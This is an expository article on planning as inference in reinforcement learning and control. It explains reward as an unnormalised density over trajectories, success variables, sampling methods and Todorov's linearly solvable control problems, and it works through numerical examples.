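# Planning as inference: reward as an unnormalised density over trajectories

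## Decisions, trajectories and conditional probability

Planning as inference is an approach to decision making, developed in artificial intelligence, control theory and cognitive science, that treats choosing an action as a problem in probability. An ordinary planner predicts the results of each available action and takes the one with the best prospects. In planning as inference, the agent instead assumes that the task has gone well, infers which actions it most probably took, and uses that inference to decide what to do.

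Researchers have defined "things went well" in different ways. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables, unobserved quantities with their own probabilities, and computed the probability of each action given that the agent reached a goal state within a specified number of steps. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, stated the idea for reward in general: the agent assumes that its actions will yield reward, then looks for the actions that make this assumption most plausible. The approach is appealing partly because any algorithm for probabilistic inference becomes a candidate algorithm for planning. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats several lines of research, including Kalman duality, maximum entropy reinforcement learning and KL-divergence control, as versions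 of one framework.

Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that the action sequence Attias's method selects does not maximise expected reward. They built a version that does, treating reward as a yes-or-no event in which "yes" is more probable when the reward is larger. The planner searches for the way of acting that makes "yes" most probable. They proved that this probability is proportional to expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. In a maze of 100 by 100 cells, where one move in five went astray at random, their planner found the same behaviour as two standard planning algorithms in every state the agent had a real chance of visiting.

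So inference and ordinary planning can agree exactly, but whether they do depends on the construction. Levine makes the probability of success an exponential function of reward, and notes that the resulting behaviour optimises a slightly different objective from the usual one. Researchers also disagree about what the planner should infer. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) argues that it should infer a whole rule of behaviour rather than a single course of events. Understanding these differences requires a few definitions.

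### States, actions and trajectories

The formal setting is the Markov decision process (the "MDP" of Tolpin's title), in which an agent and its environment interact in steps. A *state*, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a robot. An *action*, a, is what the agent does in that state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities p(s′|s, a) that the environment moves to a next state s′, given the present state and action; the vertical bar means "given". "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities do not depend on anything before the present state, so the state must include any information about the past that still affects the future.

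A *policy*, π(a|s), is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. If it gives a single action probability 1 in every state, it is deterministic. A *trajectory*, τ, is a complete sequence of states and actions from start to end of a task. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

p(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂, a₂) × …

Suppose a robot chooses "forward" with probability 0.8, and its wheels then grip and move it with probability 0.9. The trajectory in which it chooses "forward" twice and moves both times has probability (0.8 × 0.9)² ≈ 0.52. The robot can raise the 0.8 by changing its policy, but it cannot change the 0.9, which is part of the dynamics. Much of the trouble with planning as inference arises because a probability calculation does not by itself distinguish the factors an agent controls from those it does not.

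Whoever sets the task assigns each trajectory a number, its *reward* R, which is usually the sum of the rewards at each step. The standard aim in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, is to find a policy with the highest expected reward, which is the probability-weighted average of R over the trajectories the policy produces. Many formulations also discount the future, multiplying rewards by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. Levine leaves discounting out of his equations and recovers it by altering the dynamics so that the process ends with probability 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35, which is also the probability that the process lasts another ten steps.

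The *prior* is the distribution over trajectories before accounting for reward. It combines the dynamics with a default policy, often one that picks every action with equal probability. Levine uses this uniform default and notes that it loses no generality, because adding a suitable term to the rewards of some actions has the same effect as a default that favours them.

### Conditioning and unnormalised densities

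Conditioning on an event B means discarding every possibility in which B does not happen and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. In symbols, P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

A commuter travels by train or by car equally often, and arrives on time nine times in ten by train and six times in ten by car. The probability that she takes the train and is on time is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For the car it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If a colleague sees her arrive on time, the probability that she came by train is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. Planning as inference applies the same arithmetic to a future journey. The planner assumes that she will be on time and calculates the probability that she takes the train, which is again 0.6. But if she cares only about punctuality, she should take the train every day, not six days out of ten. The planner therefore needs a further rule to turn the conditional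 probability into a decision.

The figures 0.45 and 0.30 form an *unnormalised density*, a set of non-negative weights that are proportional to probabilities but need not sum to 1. Dividing each weight by their total, the *normalising constant*, gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Weights of 3 and 2 describe the same distribution. (Strictly, "density" applies to continuous quantities, where integrals replace sums, but the literature also uses it for discrete ones.) As Tolpin remarks, inference requires the density only up to a constant factor. Many sampling algorithms compare two candidates by the ratio of their weights, in which any common factor cancels. This matters for planning because totals over trajectories are often infeasible to compute. Ten possible actions at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ action sequences, although the weight of any single trajectory may be quick to compute.

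### Entropy and KL divergence

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −pᵢ log pᵢ, here with natural logarithms. A fair coin has entropy 0.693, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution, q, departs from another, p. KL(q||p) is the average, under q, of log(q/p). For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, measured against a fair coin, it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368. Measuring the fair coin against the biased one gives 0.511, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and infinite whenever q gives some probability to an outcome that has probability zero under p. An agent penalised in proportion to its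 KL divergence from the prior will therefore never do anything that has probability zero under the prior.

If p is uniform over n options, KL(q||p) equals log n minus the entropy of q, which for the coins is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Rewarding an agent for acting unpredictably therefore has the same effect as penalising it for departing from a uniform default policy, which is one reason a single method can appear in the literature under both descriptions. Botvinick and Toussaint make KL divergence central to planning as inference, where a planner reduces it by adjusting its policy to resemble the distribution it gets by assuming future reward.

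### Expected utility and a choice between two actions

Consider a task with one decision. Safe pays a reward of 2 for certain. Risky pays 4 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Three trajectories are possible, and a default policy that picks each action half the time gives them these prior probabilities:

| Trajectory | Reward | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 0.50 |
| Risky, and it pays | 4 | 0.15 |
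| Risky, and it does not pay | 0 | 0.35 |

The expected reward of Safe is 2, and that of Risky is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.2, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes Safe. Randomising does not help, because a policy that picks Risky with probability x has expected reward 2 − 0.8x, which is highest when x is 0.

Reward is a number that comes with the task, and it need not describe what the agent prefers. Decision theorists use *utility* to describe the agent's preferences. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, although infinite values, incommensurable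 goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk all challenge it.

The numbers themselves can come from preferences. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the classic result in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and it assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
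- Transitivity: an agent that likes lottery A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. An agent that prefers Safe to Risky must also prefer an even chance of Safe or nothing to an even chance of Risky or nothing.

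If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies the reading by 9/5 and adds 32 without changing the temperature being measured.

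In the two-action case, let utility equal reward, so the outcomes have utilities 0, 2 and 4. Multiplying these by 3 and adding 10 gives 10, 16 and 22. Safe then has an expected utility of 16 and Risky has 0.3 × 22 + 0.7 × 10 = 13.6, so the agent still takes Safe. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 4 and 16, which keeps the outcomes in the same order, but Safe now has an expected utility of 4 and Risky has 4.8, so the agent takes Risky. Two agents can therefore rank outcomes identically but disagree about gambles because they have different utility functions.

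The permitted changes of scale don't affect an agent's break-even probability, which is the chance of getting 4 rather than 0 that would make it indifferent between the gamble and a certain 2. For the agent whose utility is reward, this probability is 0.5 on both the original and the rescaled utilities. For the agent with squared utilities, it is 0.25. Risky offers a 0.3 chance of getting 4, which is below the first agent's break-even probability but above the second's.

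An observer can use break-even probabilities to infer an agent's utility function. Philosophers dispute whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or only a convenient way to represent preferences, but the observer can find which gambles the agent accepts and which utility function would account for them without settling that dispute. For an agent that maximises expected reward, the function is reward itself, up to a change of scale. An agent that plans by inference faces the same three trajectories, with the same rewards and prior probabilities, but it multiplies each prior probability by an exponential of the reward. Depending on how it then treats the chance involved in Risky, it may take Safe only some of the time, or it may favour Risky.

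## Reward as an unnormalised density over trajectories

An agent that plans by inference starts from the prior probability of each trajectory, p(τ), and multiplies it by exp(βR(τ)), where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and β is a positive number. The products are unnormalised weights. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, gives the *reward-weighted distribution*:

p\*(τ) = p(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / Z

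The number β is called the *inverse temperature*, a name from statistical physics. There, a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant. Reward corresponds to negative energy and β to 1/kT. Researchers derive the formula either by conditioning on an artificial event or by writing down the weights directly.

### Two derivations

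Levine attaches a *success variable* to every step of the task. This is a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes", given the state and action at step t, is exp(βrₜ), where rₜ is the reward at that step. The planner then conditions on "yes" at every step:

1. By the definition of conditional probability, p(τ | success) = p(τ) × p(success | τ) / p(success).
2. Once the trajectory is fixed, the success variables are independent of one another, so p(success | τ) = exp(βr₁) × exp(βr₂) × … × exp(βr_T).
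3. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so this product equals exp(βR(τ)).
4. The denominator p(success) is the same for every trajectory. It is the sum of all the numerators, which is Z.

The third step explains the choice of an exponential. Rewards add up over the steps of a task, while the probabilities of independent events multiply, and the exponential turns sums into products. Other ways of turning reward into a probability can lead to different behaviour.

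A probability cannot exceed 1, so this derivation requires every reward to be zero or negative. With β = 1, a reward of 2 would give success a probability of 7.39. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest possible reward from the reward at every step. Over T steps, this multiplies every trajectory's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the planner divides by Z. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), shifting any bounded reward this way does not change the optimal policy.

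That is true only if all trajectories have the same number of steps. Suppose one plan earns 1 per step for two steps and another earns 1 per step for five. Their totals are 2 and 5, but subtracting 1 from every step makes both totals 0, which erases the longer plan's advantage. To restore it, the planner must extend the shorter plan by three idle steps and subtract 1 from those as well, which gives totals of −3 and 0. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) avoids this problem by applying its constant everywhere, including in an artificial "pseudo-state", so that all values at a given step change by the same amount.

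The second derivation avoids the problem. The planner attaches to each state and action a factor exp(βrₜ), which need not be a probability. It multiplies each trajectory's prior probability by the factors along that trajectory, then divides by the sum of these products over all trajectories. Such a factor is called *undirected* because it scores a combination of variables without treating one as depending on the others. It can be any non-negative number, so a reward of 2 contributes a factor of 7.39 when β = 1. Levine credits this version to Brian Ziebart's 2010 work and regards the choice between the two derivations as a matter of notation, since both lead to the same inferences.

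The undirected version also covers rewards with no maximum to subtract, such as rewards with Gaussian noise. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) describes an exponential that exceeds 1 as "harmless for the inference itself", although its proposed model uses a bounded function. The undirected version requires only that Z be finite. Gaussian rewards meet this requirement, but a reward that takes enormous values too often would not.

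### Three plans without chance

Suppose a robot comes to a junction. By default it turns left or right with equal probability. The left road leads to destination A. The right road leads to a second junction, where the robot heads for B or C with equal probability. Its wheels never slip, so each plan produces exactly one trajectory. The rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. With β = 1, the calculation is:

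| Plan | Prior | Reward | exp(reward) | Weight | Probability after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.165 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.680 | 0.225 |
| C | 1/4 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.847 | 0.610 |

The weights add up to Z = 3.027. Subtracting the maximum reward first would give rewards of −2, −1 and 0 and success probabilities of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. The weights would then add up to 0.410, and the last column would be the same.

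The weighted distribution over trajectories also determines a policy. The robot now turns right with probability 0.225 + 0.610 = 0.835, up from 0.5. If it turns right, it heads for C with probability 0.610 / 0.835 = 0.731.

For any two plans, Z cancels, and the odds between them are the prior odds multiplied by exp(β × the difference in reward). At β = 1, each extra unit of reward therefore multiplies the odds by 2.718. Changing β changes this multiplier:

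| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.462 | 0.255 | 0.282 |
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.225 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.948 |

When β is near 0, reward has little effect and the robot follows its default policy. When β is very large, almost all the probability goes to the plan with the highest reward, or is split among tied plans in proportion to their priors. A small increase in β raises a plan's probability exactly when the plan's reward is above the current average. The average is 0.75 at β = 0 and passes B's reward of 1 at a β of about 0.35, so B's probability rises until that point and then falls. Since β only appears multiplied by reward, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward.

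The most probable plan need not be the one with the highest reward. If the default policy chose A with probability 0.9 and B and C with probability 0.05 each, A would still have a probability of 0.64 at β = 1. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (Garrett, Yan and Kingston, 2026) shows that the most probable plan is the one with the highest reward when the prior is uniform and the dynamics are deterministic. Even then, sampling may rarely produce the best plan. If 10,000 plans have reward 0 and one has reward 5, a uniform prior and β = 1 give the best plan 148 times the weight of any other, but only about 1.5% of the total probability. The number of possible plans usually grows exponentially with the length of the task, so a β that works well on short tasks may be much too small on long ones.

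### Is success a real event?

Much of the literature calls the success variable an "optimality" variable, but "yes" doesn't literally mean that the action was optimal. With the shifted rewards, B succeeds with probability 0.368, but that is not the probability that B is the best of the three plans. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the variable as a "mathematical trick" that makes the logarithm of a probability equal to reward. In *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024), the inferred policy counts as optimal only because of the conditioning, not because it minimises a stated cost. Levine's treatment also supports a non-literal reading, because he shows that the variable can be removed without affecting the inference.

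Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, instead let the variable stand for an event in the world, such as a room being clean, and treat reward as the logarithm of that event's probability. A robot vacuum cleaner never receives direct confirmation that the room is clean, so it has to estimate this from its sensor readings. Fu and colleagues train a classifier on examples of successful outcomes, such as images of the goal, and use its output as the event's probability. The user has to supply these examples, but not numerical rewards or demonstrations of how to reach the goal.

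Once the event is real, the user also has to decide whether it should happen at every step or at least once. Suppose one plan produces the event with probability 0.5 at each of three steps, and another with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The chance that the event happens at every step is 0.125 for the first plan and 0.009 for the second. The chance that it happens at least once is 0.875 for the first and 0.919 for the second, so the ranking reverses. Only the probability that it happens at every step gives the formula with summed rewards. Fu and colleagues argue that "at least once" is often closer to what people want, because someone who asks a robot to reach a place rarely cares when it arrives.

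A planner can also mix the two readings. Conkey and Hermans (2020), in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, consider robots that are unsure where their goal is, for example because the target is moving and the sensors are noisy. They define success at the final step as reaching the goal, and score the final state by its probability density under the robot's beliefs about the goal. For the earlier steps they use the usual exponential of negative cost (*cost* is reward with the sign reversed), and the success variable there has no meaning beyond the formula.

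If success is a real event, a reward of −1 means that the event happens about 37% of the time, which an observer could check by counting. Subtracting a constant from every reward would change these probabilities and make them wrong. The designer also can't choose β freely, because setting β = 2 squares each success probability, which amounts to conditioning on two independent successes instead of one. If success is only bookkeeping, there is no success rate to check, and only differences in reward matter.

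Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, criticise both readings. They say the motivation for weighting by exponentiated reward is unclear, since a rational agent should maximise expected utility. Defending the formula as a description of human error gives a designer no reason to build an agent that uses it. Conditioning on a real future event also gives the wrong answer in their main example, where Alice and Bob each go to the first of two bars 55% of the time and Alice wants to meet Bob. Conditioning on their meeting gives her a probability of 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.60 of going to the first bar. Like the commuter choosing a train, she should choose the first bar every time. They attribute the error to treating a future event as though Alice had already observed it, which implies that she knows which bar Bob will choose.

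Part of this objection applies only when outcomes are random, so it does not affect the robot at the junction, whose plans each have a certain outcome. The other part still applies, because C is better than A and B, yet a robot that samples from the reward-weighted distribution goes elsewhere 39% of the time.

### Origins

Levine traces the connection between inference and control to Rudolf Kalman. In 1960 Kalman described how a procedure for estimating a system's states from noisy measurements could also solve control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The exponential of a negative quadratic cost has the shape of a Gaussian distribution, so the same mathematics applies to both problems in this special case. The average action under the inferred policy is then the best action, which is not true in general.

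Early work in artificial intelligence conditioned on events with a plain meaning, such as reaching a goal. Attias did this in 2003, but had to fix the number of steps in advance. Toussaint and Storkey removed this restriction in 2006 by treating the task's length T as unknown, with probability γᵀ(1 − γ). Their algorithm alternates between inferring which states and actions are likely to have led to reward under the current policy and changing the policy to make reward more likely.

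The exponential form came largely from control theory. In 2006, Emanuel Todorov formulated a class of problems in which the agent effectively chooses its next state directly, which makes the equations unusually simple. Hilbert Kappen studied systems that drift and diffuse in continuous time. Levine notes in his unifying 2018 tutorial that Kappen's equations give the same solution once time is divided into steps. In work published in 2008 and 2010, Ziebart assumed that people's behaviour follows a reward-weighted distribution and searched for the reward function that best explained it. Botvinick and Toussaint proposed in 2012 that brains might plan by inference.

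### Sampling when Z is unknown

A realistic task has too many trajectories for a planner to compute Z, but the planner can sample from the reward-weighted distribution without knowing Z.

*Rejection sampling* simulates the success variable. The planner draws a trajectory from the prior and keeps it with probability exp(β(R − M)), where M is the largest possible reward. Otherwise it discards the trajectory and tries again. Out of 1,000 draws in the junction example, about 500 will be A, 250 B and 250 C. With β = 1, the planner keeps about 68, 92 and 250 of them, which are the right proportions. The method is exact but discards many draws. It keeps 41% of them here, and would keep only about one in 7,500 in a task made of ten such choices in a row.

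*Importance weighting* keeps every draw. The planner draws trajectories from any convenient distribution q, the *proposal*, and gives each one the weight p(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / q(τ). It then divides these weights by their sum over the sample. If the proposal is the prior, the weight is exp(βR). Suppose four draws from the prior are A, A, B and C. Their weights are 1, 1, 2.718 and 7.389, so C receives 7.389 / 12.107 = 0.610, which is the correct probability because this sample matches the prior exactly. Nearly a third of the time, four draws will not include C, and the planner will then give the best plan a probability of zero. The estimate improves as the number of draws increases (*SPO*, 2024).

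Uneven weights also waste draws. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 2.3 for the four draws above, so they are worth a little more than two equally weighted draws. On long tasks, the weights become so uneven that a single trajectory may carry nearly all of the total weight.

*Particle methods*, also called sequential Monte Carlo, deal with this by building trajectories one step at a time and dropping the poor ones along the way. Garrett and colleagues use the following algorithm, here with β = 1 and with costs rewritten as rewards:

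1. Start K partial trajectories, called particles, from the present state, with equal weights.
2. Extend each particle by one step. Draw an action from the prior and use the dynamics to compute the next state.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the exponential of the reward for that step.
4. Compute the effective sample size. If it has fallen below a chosen fraction of K, draw K new particles from the existing ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and make the weights equal again. This is *resampling*. It copies promising particles and usually eliminates poor ones.
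5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the planning horizon, then multiply in any reward for the final state.
6. Trace each surviving particle back through its ancestors to recover a complete sequence of actions.
7. Reduce the weighted sequences to one plan, carry out its first action, and start again from the new state.

*Critic Sequential Monte Carlo* (2022) gives much the same procedure, but resamples at every step. Garrett and colleagues found that several established planning algorithms amount to this procedure without resampling and with a different last step. Predictive sampling takes the sequence with the highest weight. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) takes a weighted average of the sequences. The cross-entropy method takes only the best few, so it uses only the order of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) relates MPPI and the cross-entropy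 method differently, by giving them different definitions of success. An average, such as MPPI's, can be a bad plan even if every sequence in it is good, for instance when half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right.

In a navigation task with 28 control points per plan, resampling cut the collision rate by 30% compared with methods that did not resample. The proposal had a larger effect on a harder task, in which a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block into position. Replacing random perturbations of the current plan with a proposal written for the task raised the success rate from 1% to 100% in simulation and from 10% to 90% on a real arm. A planner can only reweight the trajectories it draws, and random perturbations rarely produce a useful push.

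Resampling also has a weakness: it weights particles only by the reward they have collected so far. In the junction example, the robot receives no reward until it reaches its destination. After the first turn, about half the particles are on the left road, with the same weight as the rest, although the left road should have a probability of only 0.165. The planner could correct this immediately if it had the average of exp(future reward) for each road, which is 1 on the left and 5.05 on the right. Each average is a normalising constant computed from that point in the task onward.

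## The normalising constant as a measure of desirability

The weights of the robot's three plans add up to Z = 3.027 at β = 1, but this total cancels out of the odds between any two plans. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018) accordingly called Z "a meaningless number" that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The normalising constant becomes informative when the robot compares places instead of plans. The default policy favours neither road, so the odds of turning right rather than left are the ratio of the constants from each road onward, 5.05 to 1. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) note in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that the quantity is "merely a normalization constant" if the starting state is known, but that computing it for every possible starting state amounts to solving the whole problem.

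### What log Z measures

The logarithm of Z is the best score in an optimisation problem. Suppose an agent may choose any distribution q over trajectories. Its score is β times the expected reward under q, minus the KL divergence of q from the prior p. The highest score it can reach is log Z:

log Z = max over q of [β E_q(R) − KL(q||p)]

The proof uses only the definitions of the reward-weighted distribution p\* and of KL divergence:

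1. Since p\*(τ) = p(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / Z, it follows that log p(τ) = log p\*(τ) + log Z − βR(τ).
2. KL(q||p) is the average under q of log q(τ) − log p(τ). Substituting the first line gives KL(q||p) = KL(q||p\*) − log Z + β E_q(R).
3. Rearranging, β E_q(R) − KL(q||p) = log Z − KL(q||p\*).
4. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The score therefore never exceeds log Z, and it equals log Z only when q is p\*.

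An agent that samples from the reward-weighted distribution is therefore maximising something, though not expected reward alone. The third line also gives the exact loss from choosing any other distribution, which is its KL divergence from p\*. The robot's options at β = 1 include these:

| How the robot chooses | Expected reward | KL from the default | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
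| Each plan one time in three | 1.000 | 0.057 | 0.943 |
| Reward-weighted distribution | 1.445 | 0.338 | 1.108 |
| Always C | 2.000 | 1.386 | 0.614 |

The third score is log 3.027, apart from rounding in the adjacent columns. Always choosing C earns the most reward, but the default policy reaches C only one time in four, so log 4 = 1.386 is subtracted from the score. The result is 0.494 below the best score. This gap equals −log 0.610, where 0.610 is the probability of C under the reward-weighted distribution.

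Todorov brought the identity into discrete-time control in 2006. He and Dvijotham later found that others had already used it to characterise Bayesian inference. If p is a prior and exp(βR) is the likelihood of some evidence, then p\* is the posterior.

Dividing log Z by β expresses it in units of reward. For the robot at the first junction, the result is 0.785 at β = 0.1, 1.108 at β = 1 and 1.556 at β = 3. It approaches the default policy's average reward of 0.75 as β falls towards zero, and the best plan's reward of 2 as β grows. For intermediate β, it acts as a soft maximum, which gives most weight to the best outcomes but also counts the others.

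The log of the normalising constant, log Z, differs from the value an ordinary planner would compute. Suppose both roads at one fork lead to a reward of 2, while at another fork one road leads to 2 and the other to 0. An agent that chooses freely can get 2 at either fork, so an ordinary planner values them equally. At β = 1, with a default that takes each road with equal probability, log Z is 2 at the first fork but only 1.434 at the second, where the agent must depart from its default to do well. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, describes this as a preference for error tolerance, because a state scores better when several routes from it accomplish the task.

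### Todorov's linearly solvable problems

Todorov built a whole class of control problems around this identity. An ordinary controller picks an action, and the dynamics then determine the probability of each next state. In Todorov's problems the system has *passive dynamics*, p(x′|x), which are the probabilities of moving from state x to state x′ when the controller does nothing. The controller replaces them with probabilities u(x′|x) of its own choosing. At every step it pays a state cost, q(x), and a control cost, KL(u||p), for departing from the passive dynamics. (The cost q(x) has nothing to do with the distribution q in the identity above.)

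The control cost keeps the problem from being trivial. Without it, as Dvijotham and Todorov observe in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012), a controller that could reshape the transitions would move to the lowest-cost next state with certainty. Because the control cost is a KL divergence, it also rules out any move that is impossible under the passive dynamics.

In his first paper on the subject, *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov interprets the control cost as a payment. Before each move, the controller sets a price of log(u/p) on every possible next state, which is positive for states it has made more likely and negative for states it has made less likely. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if that price is negative. Its average payment is the KL divergence.

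One of his examples is a fair coin with a state cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin alone gives an average state cost of 0.5 and no control cost. Forcing it to land tails removes the state cost but adds a control cost of log 2 = 0.693. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, which gives an average state cost of 0.269 and a control cost of 0.111, or 0.380 in total.

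In a task with many steps, the controller must also consider where each move leads. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x to the end of the task, with control costs included. The solution takes three steps:

1. The best total cost from x is the state cost plus the best trade-off between control cost now and total cost later: v(x) = q(x) + min over u of [KL(u||p) + average of v(x′) under u]. This is the *Bellman equation* of the problem.
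2. The identity for log Z, with −v(x′) in the place of reward and β = 1, solves the minimisation. The minimum is −log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)), where the sum runs over next states. The controller achieves it by making u(x′|x) proportional to p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)).
3. Define z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the *desirability* of x. Substituting this and taking exponentials of both sides gives a linear equation for z.

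The results are:

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

u\*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / Σ p(y|x) z(y)

In a state that ends the task, z is the exponential of minus the final cost. The value of any state is log z(x), which is the same as −v(x). (The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the word "desirability" for a different quantity, Jeffrey desirability.)

Repeatedly substituting the first equation into itself until the task ends shows that z(x) is the average of exp(−total state cost) over trajectories that start at x and follow the passive dynamics. Desirability is therefore the normalising constant Z from x onward, with cost as negative reward and β = 1. *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014) presents both descriptions. We can calculate the controlled system's expected cost, including control costs, from uncontrolled trajectories.

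### A corridor with a pit and a goal

Consider a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. Cell 0 is a pit, cell 3 is the goal, and either one ends the task. From cells 1 and 2, the passive dynamics are a fair random walk, one cell left or right with equal probability. Steps cost nothing. The goal has a final cost of 0, so z(3) = 1, and the pit has an infinite final cost, so z(0) = 0. The linear equation then gives:

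z(1) = ½ × 0 + ½ × z(2)

z(2) = ½ × z(1) + ½ × 1

The solution is z(1) = 1/3 and z(2) = 2/3. These are also the random walk's chances of reaching the goal before the pit. In general, if steps have zero cost and each ending has either zero or infinite cost, exp(−total cost) is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its average under the passive dynamics is the probability of success. *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference* uses this relation to define the probability of success from a state as the exponential of β times the state's value after subtracting a constant.

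The controlled walk weights each step by its passive probability times the desirability of the cell it leads to. From cell 2, the weights are ½ × 1 for a step right and ½ × 1/3 for a step left, so the walker steps right with probability 3/4. From cell 1, it always steps right, because the pit has zero desirability. The controlled walk therefore reaches the goal every time, whereas the random walk starting from cell 2 falls into the pit a third of the time.

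Adding up the costs gives the same result. Changing the probabilities at cell 2 from ½ and ½ to ¾ and ¼ has a cost of 0.131, and ruling out a step left at cell 1 has a cost of log 2 = 0.693. A walker at cell 2 moves to cell 1 a quarter of the time, and the remaining cost there is v(1) = log 3 = 1.099. The total expected cost from cell 2 is therefore 0.131 + ¼ × 1.099 = 0.405, which is −log(2/3).

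The walker sometimes steps back from cell 2 because wandering costs nothing in this version, and preventing it would cost more than it saves. Now suppose that every step taken from cell 1 or 2 costs log 2. The factor exp(−q) becomes ½, so z(1) = ¼ z(2) and z(2) = ¼ z(1) + ¼. This gives z(1) = 1/15 and z(2) = 4/15, and the walker at cell 2 steps right with probability 15/16. Desirability now equals the random walk's chance of reaching the goal when each step also has a ½ chance of ending the walk in failure, which penalises long routes.

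In the corridor, Z cancels when comparing routes that start from the same cell. From cell 2, the direct route to the goal has weight ½ × ½ = 1/4, while the route that steps back once has weight (½ × ½)³ = 1/64. The first is 16 times as probable as the second whatever the value of z(2), so a planner can find the single most likely route without that value. It needs z(2) to turn 1/4 into a probability, 1/4 ÷ 4/15 = 15/16, and to determine whether cell 2 is a better place to be than cell 1.

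### What linearity buys

In an ordinary Bellman equation, the value of each state depends on the best action there, which in turn depends on the values of later states. Policy iteration, a standard method, handles this circularity by guessing a policy, solving a set of linear equations for its value, improving the policy and solving again. Todorov's problems require solving only one set of linear equations, which he equates with half a step of policy iteration.

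In matrix form, the equations are z = Mz, where M combines the passive probabilities with the factors exp(−q). The solution is an *eigenvector* of M, a vector that M only rescales, here by a factor of 1. A planner can find it by starting with a guess and multiplying by M repeatedly. In the corridor without step costs, starting from z(1) = z(2) = 1, the first three rounds give (0.5, 1), (0.5, 0.75) and (0.375, 0.75). Every two rounds reduce the errors to a quarter of their previous size. With the step cost of log 2, they reduce them to a sixteenth, in line with Todorov's general result that larger state costs speed up convergence. In his simulations on randomly generated problems, larger problems did not systematically need more rounds.

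Similar linear equations hold for tasks with a fixed number of steps and for tasks that never end, where the controller minimises its average cost per step. Discounting makes the equation nonlinear, because multiplying future costs by a factor α below 1 raises z(x′) to the power α.

Todorov also used the equation to find shortest paths in networks. The passive dynamics are a random walk along the links, and every step has a large cost ρ. The control costs are bounded, so for large ρ nearly all the total cost comes from the number of steps, and v(x)/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path. In the corridor with ρ = 40, this ratio is 1.017 at cell 2 and 2.035 at cell 1, which round down to the correct distances of 1 and 2.

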